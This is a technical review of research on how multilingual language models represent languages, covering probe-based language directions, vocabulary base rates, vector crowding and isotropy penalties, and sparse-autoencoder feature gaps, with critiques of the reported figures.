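A language direction is a direction in the space of hidden representations that separates one language from others. Researchers usually find it with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. A probe for five languages has five lists of weights and picks the language with the highest total. Each list has as many numbers as the vector, so it is also a direction in the same space. In the earlier example where only English words have a negative first number, the weights (−1, 0) would give only English words a positive total.

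*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025) reports training such probes on six models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, covering 268 layers by their count. The sentences were in English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese and came from a translated test set, with 5,000 per language for training and 2,500 for testing. At each layer, Kim and Lee took the vector of the sentence's last token, rescaled it so that layers with larger values would not have an advantage, and trained the probe to classify the sentence's language.

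They also trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries between languages. If it had done much better than the linear probe, that would have suggested the languages differ in ways that single directions do not capture. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five languages except in the last column. Guessing would give 20%.

| Model | Before the first layer | After the first layer | Linear probe, all layers | Nonlinear probe, all layers | Linear probe, Chinese only |
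|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 99.8 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 98.6 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 80.8 |
| OpenR1-7B | 18.5 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.9 | 93.4 | 85.5 | 89.9 | 71.6 |

In five of the six models, the linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one, so single directions capture nearly all the language information that the nonlinear probe could detect. The exception is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where the linear probe correctly identified only 59.2% of the Chinese sentences at the last layer.

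Kim and Lee report an average linear accuracy of 99.8%, but the averages in their table come to 93.2%. Including the starting vectors, where accuracy is at chance, would lower an average over layers, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because the six models average only 96.4% even at the last layer. The abstract of a later version, *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), no longer gives the 99.8% figure.

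### Why accuracy jumps after the first layer

Accuracy rose by 73 to 81 percentage points between the starting vectors and the output of the first layer. Kim and Lee took this as a sign that the first layer reorganises the space and that separating languages is built into the architecture.

A simpler explanation is that the probe used only the last token's vector. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends on that token alone. If a Spanish and a French sentence both end in a full stop, their last vectors are identical, so no probe can tell them apart. The first layer then mixes in information from the earlier words, which a probe can use to identify the language.

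The accuracies for individual languages support this explanation. Before the first layer, the probe scored exactly 20% in each language for Llama-3.1-8B, and 20%, 0%, 0%, 40% and 40% for OpenMath2-8B. Five training runs would produce such numbers if, in each run, the probe labelled every sentence as the same language, which it would have to do if every sentence ended in the same token.

A shared full stop could explain this for the four European languages but not for Chinese, which uses a different one. Alternatively, the software may have added the same marker to the end of every text, or padded short texts to a common length. Kim and Lee do not report which tokens came last. The figures for the three Qwen-based models are less regular, so this explanation may not fit them completely.

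Using all the words in a sentence would show whether the languages are already separate before the first layer. They probably are, since most words belong to only one of the five languages.

### Languages with less text

Kim and Lee tested five languages that all have plenty of text online, so their experiment cannot show whether a model marks under-represented languages less clearly. Martins and Dunn's classifier provides better evidence because it covered about 200 languages, but it could still fail on some of the smallest ones despite its high average score.

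Models can differ widely in how well they name the language of a text. *NusaAksara* (2025), a test built from books in eight traditional Indonesian scripts, also includes versions of the texts in Latin letters. GPT-4o correctly identified 99.4% of the Balinese texts in Latin letters, while Gemini Flash identified only 0.4%. Gemini Flash correctly identified all the Sundanese texts but tended to answer "Javanese" for other languages.

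A model that gives the wrong answer may still have different vectors for Balinese and Javanese, without having learned which one people call Balinese. A probe could test this, because it needs only a consistent difference between the vectors.

### Comparing language directions with the vocabulary

Kim and Lee next used cosine similarity to find which vocabulary entries lie closest to each language direction. At each layer $\ell$, they assigned every token $v$ to the language with the most similar direction:

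$$L^*(v,\ell) = \underset{L}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \cos\left(\mathbf{e}_v, \mathbf{w}_L^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the stored vector for the token and $\mathbf{w}_L^{(\ell)}$ is the direction for language $L$. For each language, they then found the peak layer, where the most tokens were assigned to that language, and calculated three measures. The last column is an invented example of a model with 20 layers and 1,000 vocabulary entries. Its peak layer for Chinese is layer 5, where 300 tokens are assigned to Chinese and 45 of these contain Chinese characters.

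| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PeakDepth | position of the peak layer, from 0 (start) to 1 (end) | 0.25 |
| PeakVocab | share of the vocabulary assigned to the language at that layer | 30% |
| Match@Peak | share of those assigned tokens whose text is in the language | 15% |

Kim and Lee base their main claim about training data on Match@Peak. They compared two English-centred models (Llama-3.1-8B and OpenMath2-8B) with three models trained on more Chinese (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OpenR1-7B). They say, without giving a source, that Chinese makes up under 5% of the training text for the first two and about 20% for the other three. The table shows the average Match@Peak in per cent.

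| Models | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-centred | 69.05 | 3.90 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Trained on more Chinese | 54.13 | 16.43 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The Chinese score is 4.21 times as high in the models trained on more Chinese. Kim and Lee concluded that the mix of languages in the training data has a lasting effect on the geometry of a model's representations, and that a language with enough text gets a clearer direction.

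### Why Spanish, French and German score so low

In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, Kim and Lee's linear probe recognised Spanish, French and German with an average accuracy of 94% to 97%. German had the lowest Match@Peak in every model, but was no harder to recognise than the others. The probe results do not support their suggestion that these three languages have less distinct representations because they have less training text or share a script.

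The low scores probably come from how Kim and Lee assigned tokens to languages. They recognised Chinese by its characters and the three European languages by accented and other special letters. The Spanish word *casa* ("house") has no accent, so this rule would not count it as Spanish, even if it lies close to the Spanish direction.

The results for Chinese are also evidence against reading Match@Peak as a measure of clarity. Chinese had the highest Match@Peak after English in every model, but the lowest or joint lowest probe accuracy in five of the six. Probe accuracy for Chinese was lower in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OpenR1-7B than in either of the English-centred models.

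### Would random directions give the same result?

Match@Peak depends on how many Chinese tokens the vocabulary contains. If 4% of a vocabulary is Chinese and a direction attracts tokens at random, about 4% of the tokens it attracts will be Chinese. Kim and Lee did not compare their scores with this base rate, but counts from other studies allow a rough comparison.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 25,000 Chinese tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary of 151,000, or 16.6%. *NusaAksara* sorts Llama 3.1's vocabulary by script, and the tokens it labels as Japanese, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese add up to 4.2%. The Japanese label seems to include characters that Chinese also uses, but it probably includes purely Japanese ones too, so the Chinese share may be somewhat lower.

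GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4o share a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues labelled over 3,500 Chinese tokens of two or more characters in it. *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) reports that about 2,100 of 4,895 Chinese characters also have their own token. These two groups of tokens make up roughly 3% of the vocabulary.

| Model | Chinese share of vocabulary (%) | Chinese Match@Peak (%) | Match@Peak divided by share |
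|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6 | 17.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.6 | 15.7 | 0.9 |
| OpenR1-7B | 16.6 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | about 3 | 6.0 | about 2 |

In the five models behind the fourfold difference, the tokens closest to the Chinese direction were about as likely to be Chinese as tokens picked at random. The Chinese share of the vocabulary is also about four times as high in Qwen2.5 as in Llama 3.1. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so even an untrained model with random vectors should show about the same difference. The training mix may still influence the difference indirectly, since a developer who plans to train on a lot of Chinese has a reason to include more Chinese tokens in the vocabulary.

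English fits the same pattern. According to *NusaAksara*, tokens in Latin script make up 76% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary and 63% of Sailor-7B's. Sailor-7B is built on an earlier version of Qwen. If Kim and Lee's rule counts most unaccented Latin text as English, much of the gap between 69% and 54% could also come from this difference in vocabulary.

The counts are approximate. Up to 18.3% of Sailor's vocabulary is Chinese according to the script labels in *NusaAksara*, compared with 16.6% of Qwen2.5's. Zhang and colleagues also report 43,000 Chinese tokens for Llama 3, which would be a third of its vocabulary. That figure is almost certainly wrong, because they say Llama 3 added only 28,000 tokens to an older vocabulary of 100,000. The older vocabulary was GPT-4's, in which Haslett found that 89% of Chinese characters have no token of their own.

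The base-rate explanation fits GPT-OSS-20B less well. Its score is about twice the estimated share, which could mean that its Chinese direction does pick out Chinese tokens. But the estimate leaves out rarer characters and some Japanese words written in Chinese characters, so the true ratio may be lower. Kim and Lee could settle the question by recalculating Match@Peak with random directions in place of the language directions.

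### Other problems with Match@Peak

Match@Peak could not be high even if the language directions were perfect, because every token, including Arabic words, numbers and code, must be assigned to one of the five languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, 38.9% of the vocabulary was assigned to the Chinese direction at its peak layer, but only about 4.2% of the vocabulary is Chinese. Even if the assigned tokens had included every Chinese token, Match@Peak would have been only 11%. Choosing the layer where a direction is assigned the most tokens makes this worse.

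The comparison also shares a weakness with the logit lens, because a direction from an early layer may have no meaningful relation to the stored vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the peaks for English, French and Chinese all came in the first seventh of the model's layers. This could explain why their Chinese tokens look like a random sample.

A model can have many Chinese tokens in its vocabulary without handling them well. Zhang and colleagues judged that 46.6% of the tokens with more than two Chinese characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary came from pornography, gambling or other unwanted content. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of the normal Chinese tokens in their test but only 43.7% of the unwanted ones. Match@Peak counts both kinds as Chinese, so it is a poor measure of how well a model represents the language.

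### Can later training change the geometry?

Kim and Lee argue that adjustments after pretraining cannot fundamentally change this geometry, and that fairness between languages therefore has to come from the original training mix. They did not test this by comparing models before and after training on more text in an underrepresented language.

In their results, Match@Peak for Chinese changed little when models were trained further for maths, both from Llama-3.1-8B to OpenMath2-8B and from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That would be expected if the score mostly reflects the vocabulary, which further training usually leaves unchanged.

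Other measures changed considerably between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The linear probe's accuracy on Chinese at the last layer fell from 99.6% to 85.4%, and the share of the vocabulary closest to the Chinese direction rose from 23% to 57%. The peak layer for German moved from near the start of the model to the end. Some of these changes may be noise in the method, but they don't suggest that the geometry is fixed.

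Experiments on continued pretraining, which trains a finished base model further on text in a target language, support the same conclusion. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, for example, continued pretraining strengthened the late-layer features for the target language.

### Overlap between related languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, measured how much language directions overlap. They studied four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, they collected word pairs with the same meaning, subtracted one word's stored output vector from the other's, and averaged the differences. This average is the direction from one language to the other.

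Ordinary cosine similarity can exaggerate the overlap between two directions if all the vectors in a vocabulary vary mostly along the same few lines. Marinov and colleagues corrected for this with an adjusted product:

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \gamma'$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are two directions, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vocabulary's vectors vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the vocabulary has a variance of 100 in the first number and 1 in the second, their adjusted product is 10 × 10 / 100 − 1 × 1 / 1 = 0. Their cosine similarity was high only because the vocabulary's vectors vary so much in the first number. Kim and Lee used ordinary cosine similarity, so their comparisons did not correct for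 this.

After the correction, most pairs of directions without a language in common were nearly at right angles. Marinov and colleagues point out that this alone proves little, because directions in a space with many dimensions are often nearly at right angles anyway. The exceptions, which are more informative, followed known relationships between languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also helped separate French from Spanish text, although it was derived from neither French nor Spanish.

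Languages in the same family also formed a regular shape. The four Germanic languages lay at the corners of a tetrahedron, with more similar languages closer together. Any four points not in one plane form a tetrahedron, so the distances are better evidence of family structure than the shape.

Some of the overlap comes from spelling rather than meaning. Directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, because German capitalises all its nouns.

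These results offer another explanation for why a model might mark Spanish and French less distinctly than Spanish and Chinese. Kim and Lee attribute such overlap partly to a shortage of data, whereas Marinov and colleagues link it to similarity between languages. Overlap can even help with a language that has little text, because the model may apply what it has learned about related languages.

Marinov and colleagues suggest that a safety filter developed in English may carry over partly to Spanish or Portuguese but less well to more distant languages, though they did not test any filters. They added language directions to a model's vectors, which made words in the target language more likely as the next token but gave little reliable control over longer text.

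Better control over the output language may require a more precise target. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues propose in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* that a small set of dimensions controls the switch into the output language, and that these dimensions stay at the same positions from the middle layers to the last.

Marinov and colleagues chose eight widely spoken languages that use the Latin script. Their method would be hard to apply to many under-represented languages because it needs pairs of translations in which each word is a single token. The Fijian word *mataka* ("morning"), for example, would probably not qualify. A language with fewer whole words in the vocabulary provides fewer pairs for estimating its direction.

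## How well a model tells words apart within each language

A model can recognise every Fijian sentence as Fijian and still have trouble telling *ika* ("fish") from *mataka* ("morning"). In nine open models, a language's vectors in the last layer tend to be more crowded together when the language has less text online. But training that greatly reduced the crowding hardly improved the models' answers, so crowding looks more like a result of having little text than a cause of errors.

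### Why the vectors of rare words crowd together

Representational degeneration occurs when token vectors crowd into a narrow part of the available space. Gao, He and colleagues studied it in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019), which examined the stored vectors that a model compares with its last hidden representation to choose the next token. In a model trained to translate English into German, these vectors formed a narrow cone, and almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity.

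In their explanation, each training step moves the stored vector of the correct token towards the current hidden representation and moves all the other stored vectors away from it. A common word is often the correct token, so its vector settles near the contexts where it occurs. A rare word like *ika* is almost never the correct token, so training pushes its vector away from nearly every context. The same happens to the vector for *mataka*, so the two drift in the same direction.

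Gao and colleagues also worked out when this can happen to a word that never occurs in the training text. It requires a single direction that leads away from every hidden representation, which exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden representations is zero. They argue that this condition nearly always holds in practice.

The proof is about stored vectors, whereas Meyer and Buys measured hidden representations. Hidden representations in the last layer have to match the stored vectors, so crowding in one set could lead to crowding in the other, but the proof does not show this.

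### What cosine similarity and IsoScore respond to

Meyer and Buys used two measures of crowding. For average cosine similarity, they drew $N$ = 1,000 random pairs of tokens from sentences in one language and computed

$$\text{CosSim} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos(\mathbf{a}_n, \mathbf{b}_n), \qquad \cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

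where $\mathbf{a}_n$ and $\mathbf{b}_n$ are the hidden representations of the two tokens in pair $n$ at a given layer. The result is near 1 if almost all the vectors point the same way.

Vectors with a high cosine similarity are not necessarily close together. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, but the distance between them is unchanged. Such a shift need not do any harm. Adding the same vector to every last-layer vector changes each vocabulary entry's score by an amount that is the same in every context, so the model can still respond to the differences between contexts.

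The vectors in real models are shifted far from zero. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) averaged the vectors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the entries of the average ranged from −32 to 198. They argue that average cosine similarity therefore cannot measure isotropy. Vectors are isotropic when they vary equally in all directions, and anisotropic when most of the variation lies in a few.

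Their own measure, IsoScore, uses only the variation. It turns the axes so that the first captures as much of the variation as possible, the next as much as possible of what remains, and so on. It then compares the variances along these axes. The published formula has several steps, but they simplify to

$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{d-1}$$

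where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along axis $i$ and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The number $k$ is roughly how many dimensions the vectors really use. If vectors with nine dimensions vary equally along three axes and not at all along the other six, $k$ is 3 and the IsoScore is 0.25.

An invented example with four vectors shows how differently the two measures behave.

| Vectors | Average cosine similarity | IsoScore |
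|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | −0.33 | 1 |
| the same, with (3, 3) added to each | 0.96 | 1 |
| the original four, with the first number multiplied by 10 | −0.33 | 0.02 |

In the example, shifting the vectors changes only the cosine similarity, and stretching them along one axis changes only the IsoScore. A shift can raise cosine similarity while leaving the vectors just as separable, although Meyer and Buys treat cosine similarity as a measure of how separable individual vectors are.

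### Crowding in 30 languages

Meyer and Buys computed both measures for 30 languages at every layer of nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They then correlated the results with the size of each language's section of MADLAD-400, using rank correlation, which compares only the order of the languages. For cosine similarity, a value of −1 would mean that a language with less text always has more similar vectors. For IsoScore, a positive value means that languages with less text tend to use the space less evenly.

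| Model | Cosine similarity, halfway | Cosine similarity, final layer | IsoScore, halfway | IsoScore, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.89 | −0.88 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.89 | −0.90 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.93 | −0.95 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.85 | −0.73 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.91 | −0.74 | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.89 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.70 |
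| Gemma 3 1B | 0.47 | −0.42 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.75 | −0.40 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.71 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

In the final layer, languages with less text tended to have more crowded vectors in every model and on both measures. The correlation was strongest in Llama and weakest in Gemma, the most multilingual of the three families. With 30 languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance, so the figures for Gemma 3 12B would not be convincing on their own. The pattern was less consistent in earlier layers. A quarter of the way through the Gemma models, it was reversed, and languages with more text tended to have more similar vectors, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.80.

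The absolute level of crowding also differs between the families. Gemma's vectors are very similar in most layers, then spread out sharply in the last. Meyer and Buys suggest that Gemma's larger vocabulary requires more distinct vectors where the model predicts a token, and that extra rescaling steps within each layer keep the vectors similar before that. They did not test either explanation.

Some of these correlations could come from a difference between the 17 African languages, which fill the lower three tiers, and the other 13. If every African language had more crowded vectors than every other language, and the order within each group were random, the rank correlation would average −0.74. The final-layer correlations for Qwen are no stronger than that, but the Llama correlations are stronger, so in the Llama models crowding must also vary with the amount of text within at least one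 of the groups.

Sampling noise is less of a concern, because it would tend to weaken a correlation with the amount of text, not create one. Rudman and colleagues do warn that 1,000 pairs are too few for a reliable average cosine similarity, and they used 250,000 themselves. IsoScore, by contrast, comes out too low when there are not many more vectors than dimensions. Meyer and Buys used 5,000 vectors per language, and those in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions. Since the sample was the same size for every language, the ranking is probably more reliable than the scores. The differences in IsoScore between tiers were too small to see clearly in their plots.

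### Amharic and the effect of splitting words

Amharic's crowding consistently differed from what its amount of text would predict. Meyer and Buys attribute the difference to its script, because Amharic is the only one of the 30 languages not written in Latin letters and shares no tokens with the others. The overall pattern remained when they left Amharic out.

Tokenization may distort the Amharic figures in a more basic way. Somide counted 11.90 tokens per Amharic word with Llama 3.1's tokenizer and 3.04 with Gemma 4's. Amharic words in Meyer and Buys's training corpus average about four letters, and each letter takes three bytes, so Llama 3.1's tokenizer must split Amharic into pieces of little more than one byte each. A random pair of Amharic tokens in Llama is therefore a pair of letter fragments, and their similarity is weak evidence of how well the model distinguishes Amharic words.

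Word fragments could also raise the average similarity. The standard encoding writes each Amharic letter as three bytes, and the first byte is nearly always the same. If every byte were its own token, a third of all tokens would be that byte, and about one random pair in nine would be that byte twice. Languages in Latin script avoid this extreme, but those with little text tend to have fewer whole words in the vocabulary. The tokenizer could therefore account for part of the link between crowding and lack of text.

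Some evidence that splitting matters comes from English. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) compared pairs of words that the model BERT stores whole, such as "accordion" and "guitar", with pairs that it splits, such as "tomfoolery" and "loafing". In BERT and similar models, the vectors of two split words were generally more similar than those of two whole words. But the models represented split words better than whole ones among nouns with several meanings, so higher similarity didn't always mean poorer vectors.

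This result does not transfer directly, because Garí Soler and colleagues compared whole words, while Meyer and Buys compared single tokens. Garí Soler and colleagues built one vector from the pieces of each split word, and combining pieces can itself make vectors more alike.

Splitting also does not easily explain the differences between model families. The tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 split Wolof to a similar degree, for example, but the link between crowding and lack of text is far weaker in Gemma than in Llama. Repeating the measurement using only whole-word tokens would test the role of splitting directly, as would comparing languages with similar amounts of text but different numbers of tokens per word.

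### Training a model to spread its vectors out

If crowding causes errors, reducing it should make a model more accurate. To test this, Meyer and Buys continued pretraining each of the nine models on each of ten African languages separately, using between 6 million words of text (Oromo) and 152 million (Hausa). They did this once with the ordinary loss and once with each of two penalties added to it.

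One penalty, CosReg, was proposed by Gao and colleagues for stored vectors. Applied to the $M$ hidden representations in a batch of text, it gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CosReg}} = \mathcal{L} + w\,\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss and $w$ is the weight of the penalty, here 1. The more similar the vectors are, the higher the loss. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised translation quality between English and German by about one point on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations.

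The other penalty, I-STAR, comes from Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{I-STAR}} = \mathcal{L} + w\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^{\star})$$

IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore that works on small batches. It combines the variation in the batch with the variation in a much larger reference sample, which Meyer and Buys took from 250,000 tokens. When its weight is positive, the penalty pushes the model to use more dimensions evenly.

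Meyer and Buys applied both penalties only to the last layer. The table shows the change in that layer's average cosine similarity from the base model, and the average accuracy on IrokoBench in per cent.

| Model | Similarity: ordinary training | Similarity: CosReg | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: CosReg | Accuracy: I-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.096 | −0.278 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
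| Gemma 3 1B | −0.016 | −0.222 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.105 | −0.620 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.023 | −0.176 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.095 | −0.491 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.020 | −0.204 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.020 | −0.202 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.004 | −0.691 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
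| Gemma 3 12B | +0.054 | −0.180 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.2 |

Both penalties changed the geometry of all nine models as intended. CosReg lowered similarity, and I-STAR raised the IsoScore by 0.001 to 0.029. But the penalties barely changed accuracy compared with ordinary continued pretraining. On average, CosReg scored less than 0.1 points higher, and I-STAR scored slightly lower. In Gemma 3 12B, ordinary continued pretraining added 3.3 points, and CosReg added another 0.1.

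Meyer and Buys emphasise the maths problems, the hardest part of the test, where CosReg helped most of the larger models. Gemma 3 12B's score rose from 15.6% to 16.5% with no worked examples, but stayed at 28.2% with eight. The 0.9-point gain is about two more correct answers out of 250 in each language. The study reports only one score for each combination of model, language and method, so a difference this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

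### Is crowding a cause or a symptom?

A shortage of text might crowd the vectors, which then causes errors, or it might cause both problems separately. The results fit the second possibility better. In Qwen3 8B, CosReg cut similarity by 0.69 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. With ordinary training, the only two models whose vectors became more similar, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, gained 1.7 and 3.3 points, while the three whose similarity fell most gained 0.3 points or lost accuracy. A model can evidently get much better at a language without spreading out its last-layer vectors.

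The smallest models provide little evidence for this argument. They score 20% to 22% on the combined test, where random guessing would get about 19%, so they have learned too little of these languages for any change in geometry to visibly affect their answers.

CosReg is also a weak test of whether poorly separated words cause errors, because a model can lower the penalty without separating them. Gao and colleagues show that if each vector is scaled to length 1, the sum in the penalty equals the squared length of the vectors' total, minus a constant. The easiest way to reduce that sum is to remove the common shift, so that the vectors point in all directions and cancel out. In the four-vector example, subtracting (3, 3) from each vector would lower the average similarity from 0.96 to −0.33 and leave every distance unchanged.

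Rudman and Eickhoff found that this largely happens. When they applied CosReg to three English models, the average vector changed, mostly in one dimension, while isotropy remained extremely low. The African results look similar: CosReg left the IsoScore unchanged in one model and slightly lowered it in the other eight. Zhang, Gao and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that, under certain conditions, the penalty is not enough to prevent degeneration.

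A shift cannot explain the whole pattern across languages, since shifts don't affect IsoScore, which still correlated with the amount of text. But uneven use of the space may not be a defect either. Rudman and Eickhoff trained their English models on nine tasks, and results usually improved when they used I-STAR with a negative weight, which makes the vectors *less* isotropic. They argue that a classifier needs vectors to form clusters, and perfectly even vectors have none. Meyer and Buys also tried negative weights in pilot runs and found no benefit, so neither direction seems to matter much for continued pretraining.

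The damage may also occur before the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, crowding follows the amount of text almost as closely halfway through the model as at the end, and penalties on the last layer had a negligible effect on other layers. Qian and Scherrer's experiments with swapped vectors suggest that many wrong answers arise by the middle of the model. Meyer and Buys tried CosReg on more layers in pilot runs with three languages and got no better results, but there too the penalty may only have removed a shift.

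### Weaker features in languages with less text

In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for unequal representation in individual features instead of whole vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. It resembles the transcoders that Harrasse and colleagues used, but it rebuilds the vector itself instead of imitating part of the model.

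Sin and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features in each of its 26 layers. For each feature, they collected English phrases that activated it strongly and had software translate them into nine languages. They then measured how strongly the translations activated the same feature. At each layer $l$, they compared two groups of languages:

$$\Delta A_l = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{med-low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}} \times 100$$

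$\bar{A}_{\text{high}}$ is the average activation for English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian, and $\bar{A}_{\text{med-low}}$ is the average for Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam. The gap between the two averages was 18% at the first layer, peaked at 26.27% a quarter of the way through the model and was 19.89% at the last layer.

The design exaggerates this gap. The phrases were chosen because they activated the features strongly in English, so almost any translation would activate them less. English is also in only one of the groups. If all nine other languages activated the features at 36% of the English level, the formula would still give a gap of 26%. Translation software also makes more mistakes in languages with less text, and a mistranslated phrase may not contain the concept.

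Marathi and Malayalam had the weakest activations. Across the nine languages, the gap in activation strength from English correlated at −0.93 to −0.95 with accuracy on three tests. With only nine languages, this cannot show whether weak activations cause errors or merely accompany them. Cosine similarity revealed little of the problem. In the middle layers, most translations had a similarity above 0.8 with the English original, though a shift shared by all languages can also inflate such comparisons.

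Sin and colleagues then trained the model to give translations the same activations as the English phrases. The loss for each phrase was

$$|u_l - v_l| + \alpha\,\lVert u_l - u_{\text{orig},l}\rVert^2$$

where $u_l$ and $v_l$ are the activations for the English phrase and its translation, and $u_{\text{orig},l}$ is the English activation before training. The first term closes the gap, and the second keeps the English activations from changing. Training on 4,000 samples raised activations at layer 20 by 88% in Malayalam and 94% in Marathi, while English kept over 90% of its original level.

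The abstract reports "modest but consistent improvements" in accuracy, but the detailed results for Malayalam are mixed. All three tests have four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Questions | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2,497 | 26.34 | 27.77 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 12,414 | 29.05 | 25.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 6,019 | 29.44 | 27.03 |

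The gain on ARC-Challenge is small enough to be chance, but the loss on MMLU is too large to be chance and took the model back to the level of guessing. Nearly doubling the activations in Malayalam therefore did not add to the model's knowledge, and seems to have damaged some of the little it had.

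## Which measures of cross-language sharing can be trusted

A sharing measure estimates how similarly a model represents different languages. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four such measures on 21 models. Only one, Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO), stayed reliably linked to how well a model transfers what it has learned in English to other languages. None of the ten languages they tested is low-resource, so it is uncertain whether ILO works for low-resource languages, where an auditor would need it most.

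### What a sharing measure is for

Cross-lingual transfer should be easier if a model has similar vectors for translations such as *ika* and "fish". A sharing measure quantifies this similarity in the model's hidden representations. It needs text but not the test questions that many languages lack.

Developers can also use a measure of cross-language sharing to check whether further training has made a model worse in other languages. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, trained models on maths problems in a single language, which disrupted the alignment between languages in the early layers. When they kept those layers fixed, the languages stayed aligned and the models did better in the other languages.

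### Comparing translations with CKA and ANC

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) both need parallel text. Holmström and colleagues averaged the token vectors in each sentence to get one vector per sentence. Let the rows of $X$ be these vectors in one language and the rows of $Y$ those of the translations, with the mean of each column subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}, \qquad \text{ANC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\rho(X_{:,j},Y_{:,j})\right|$$

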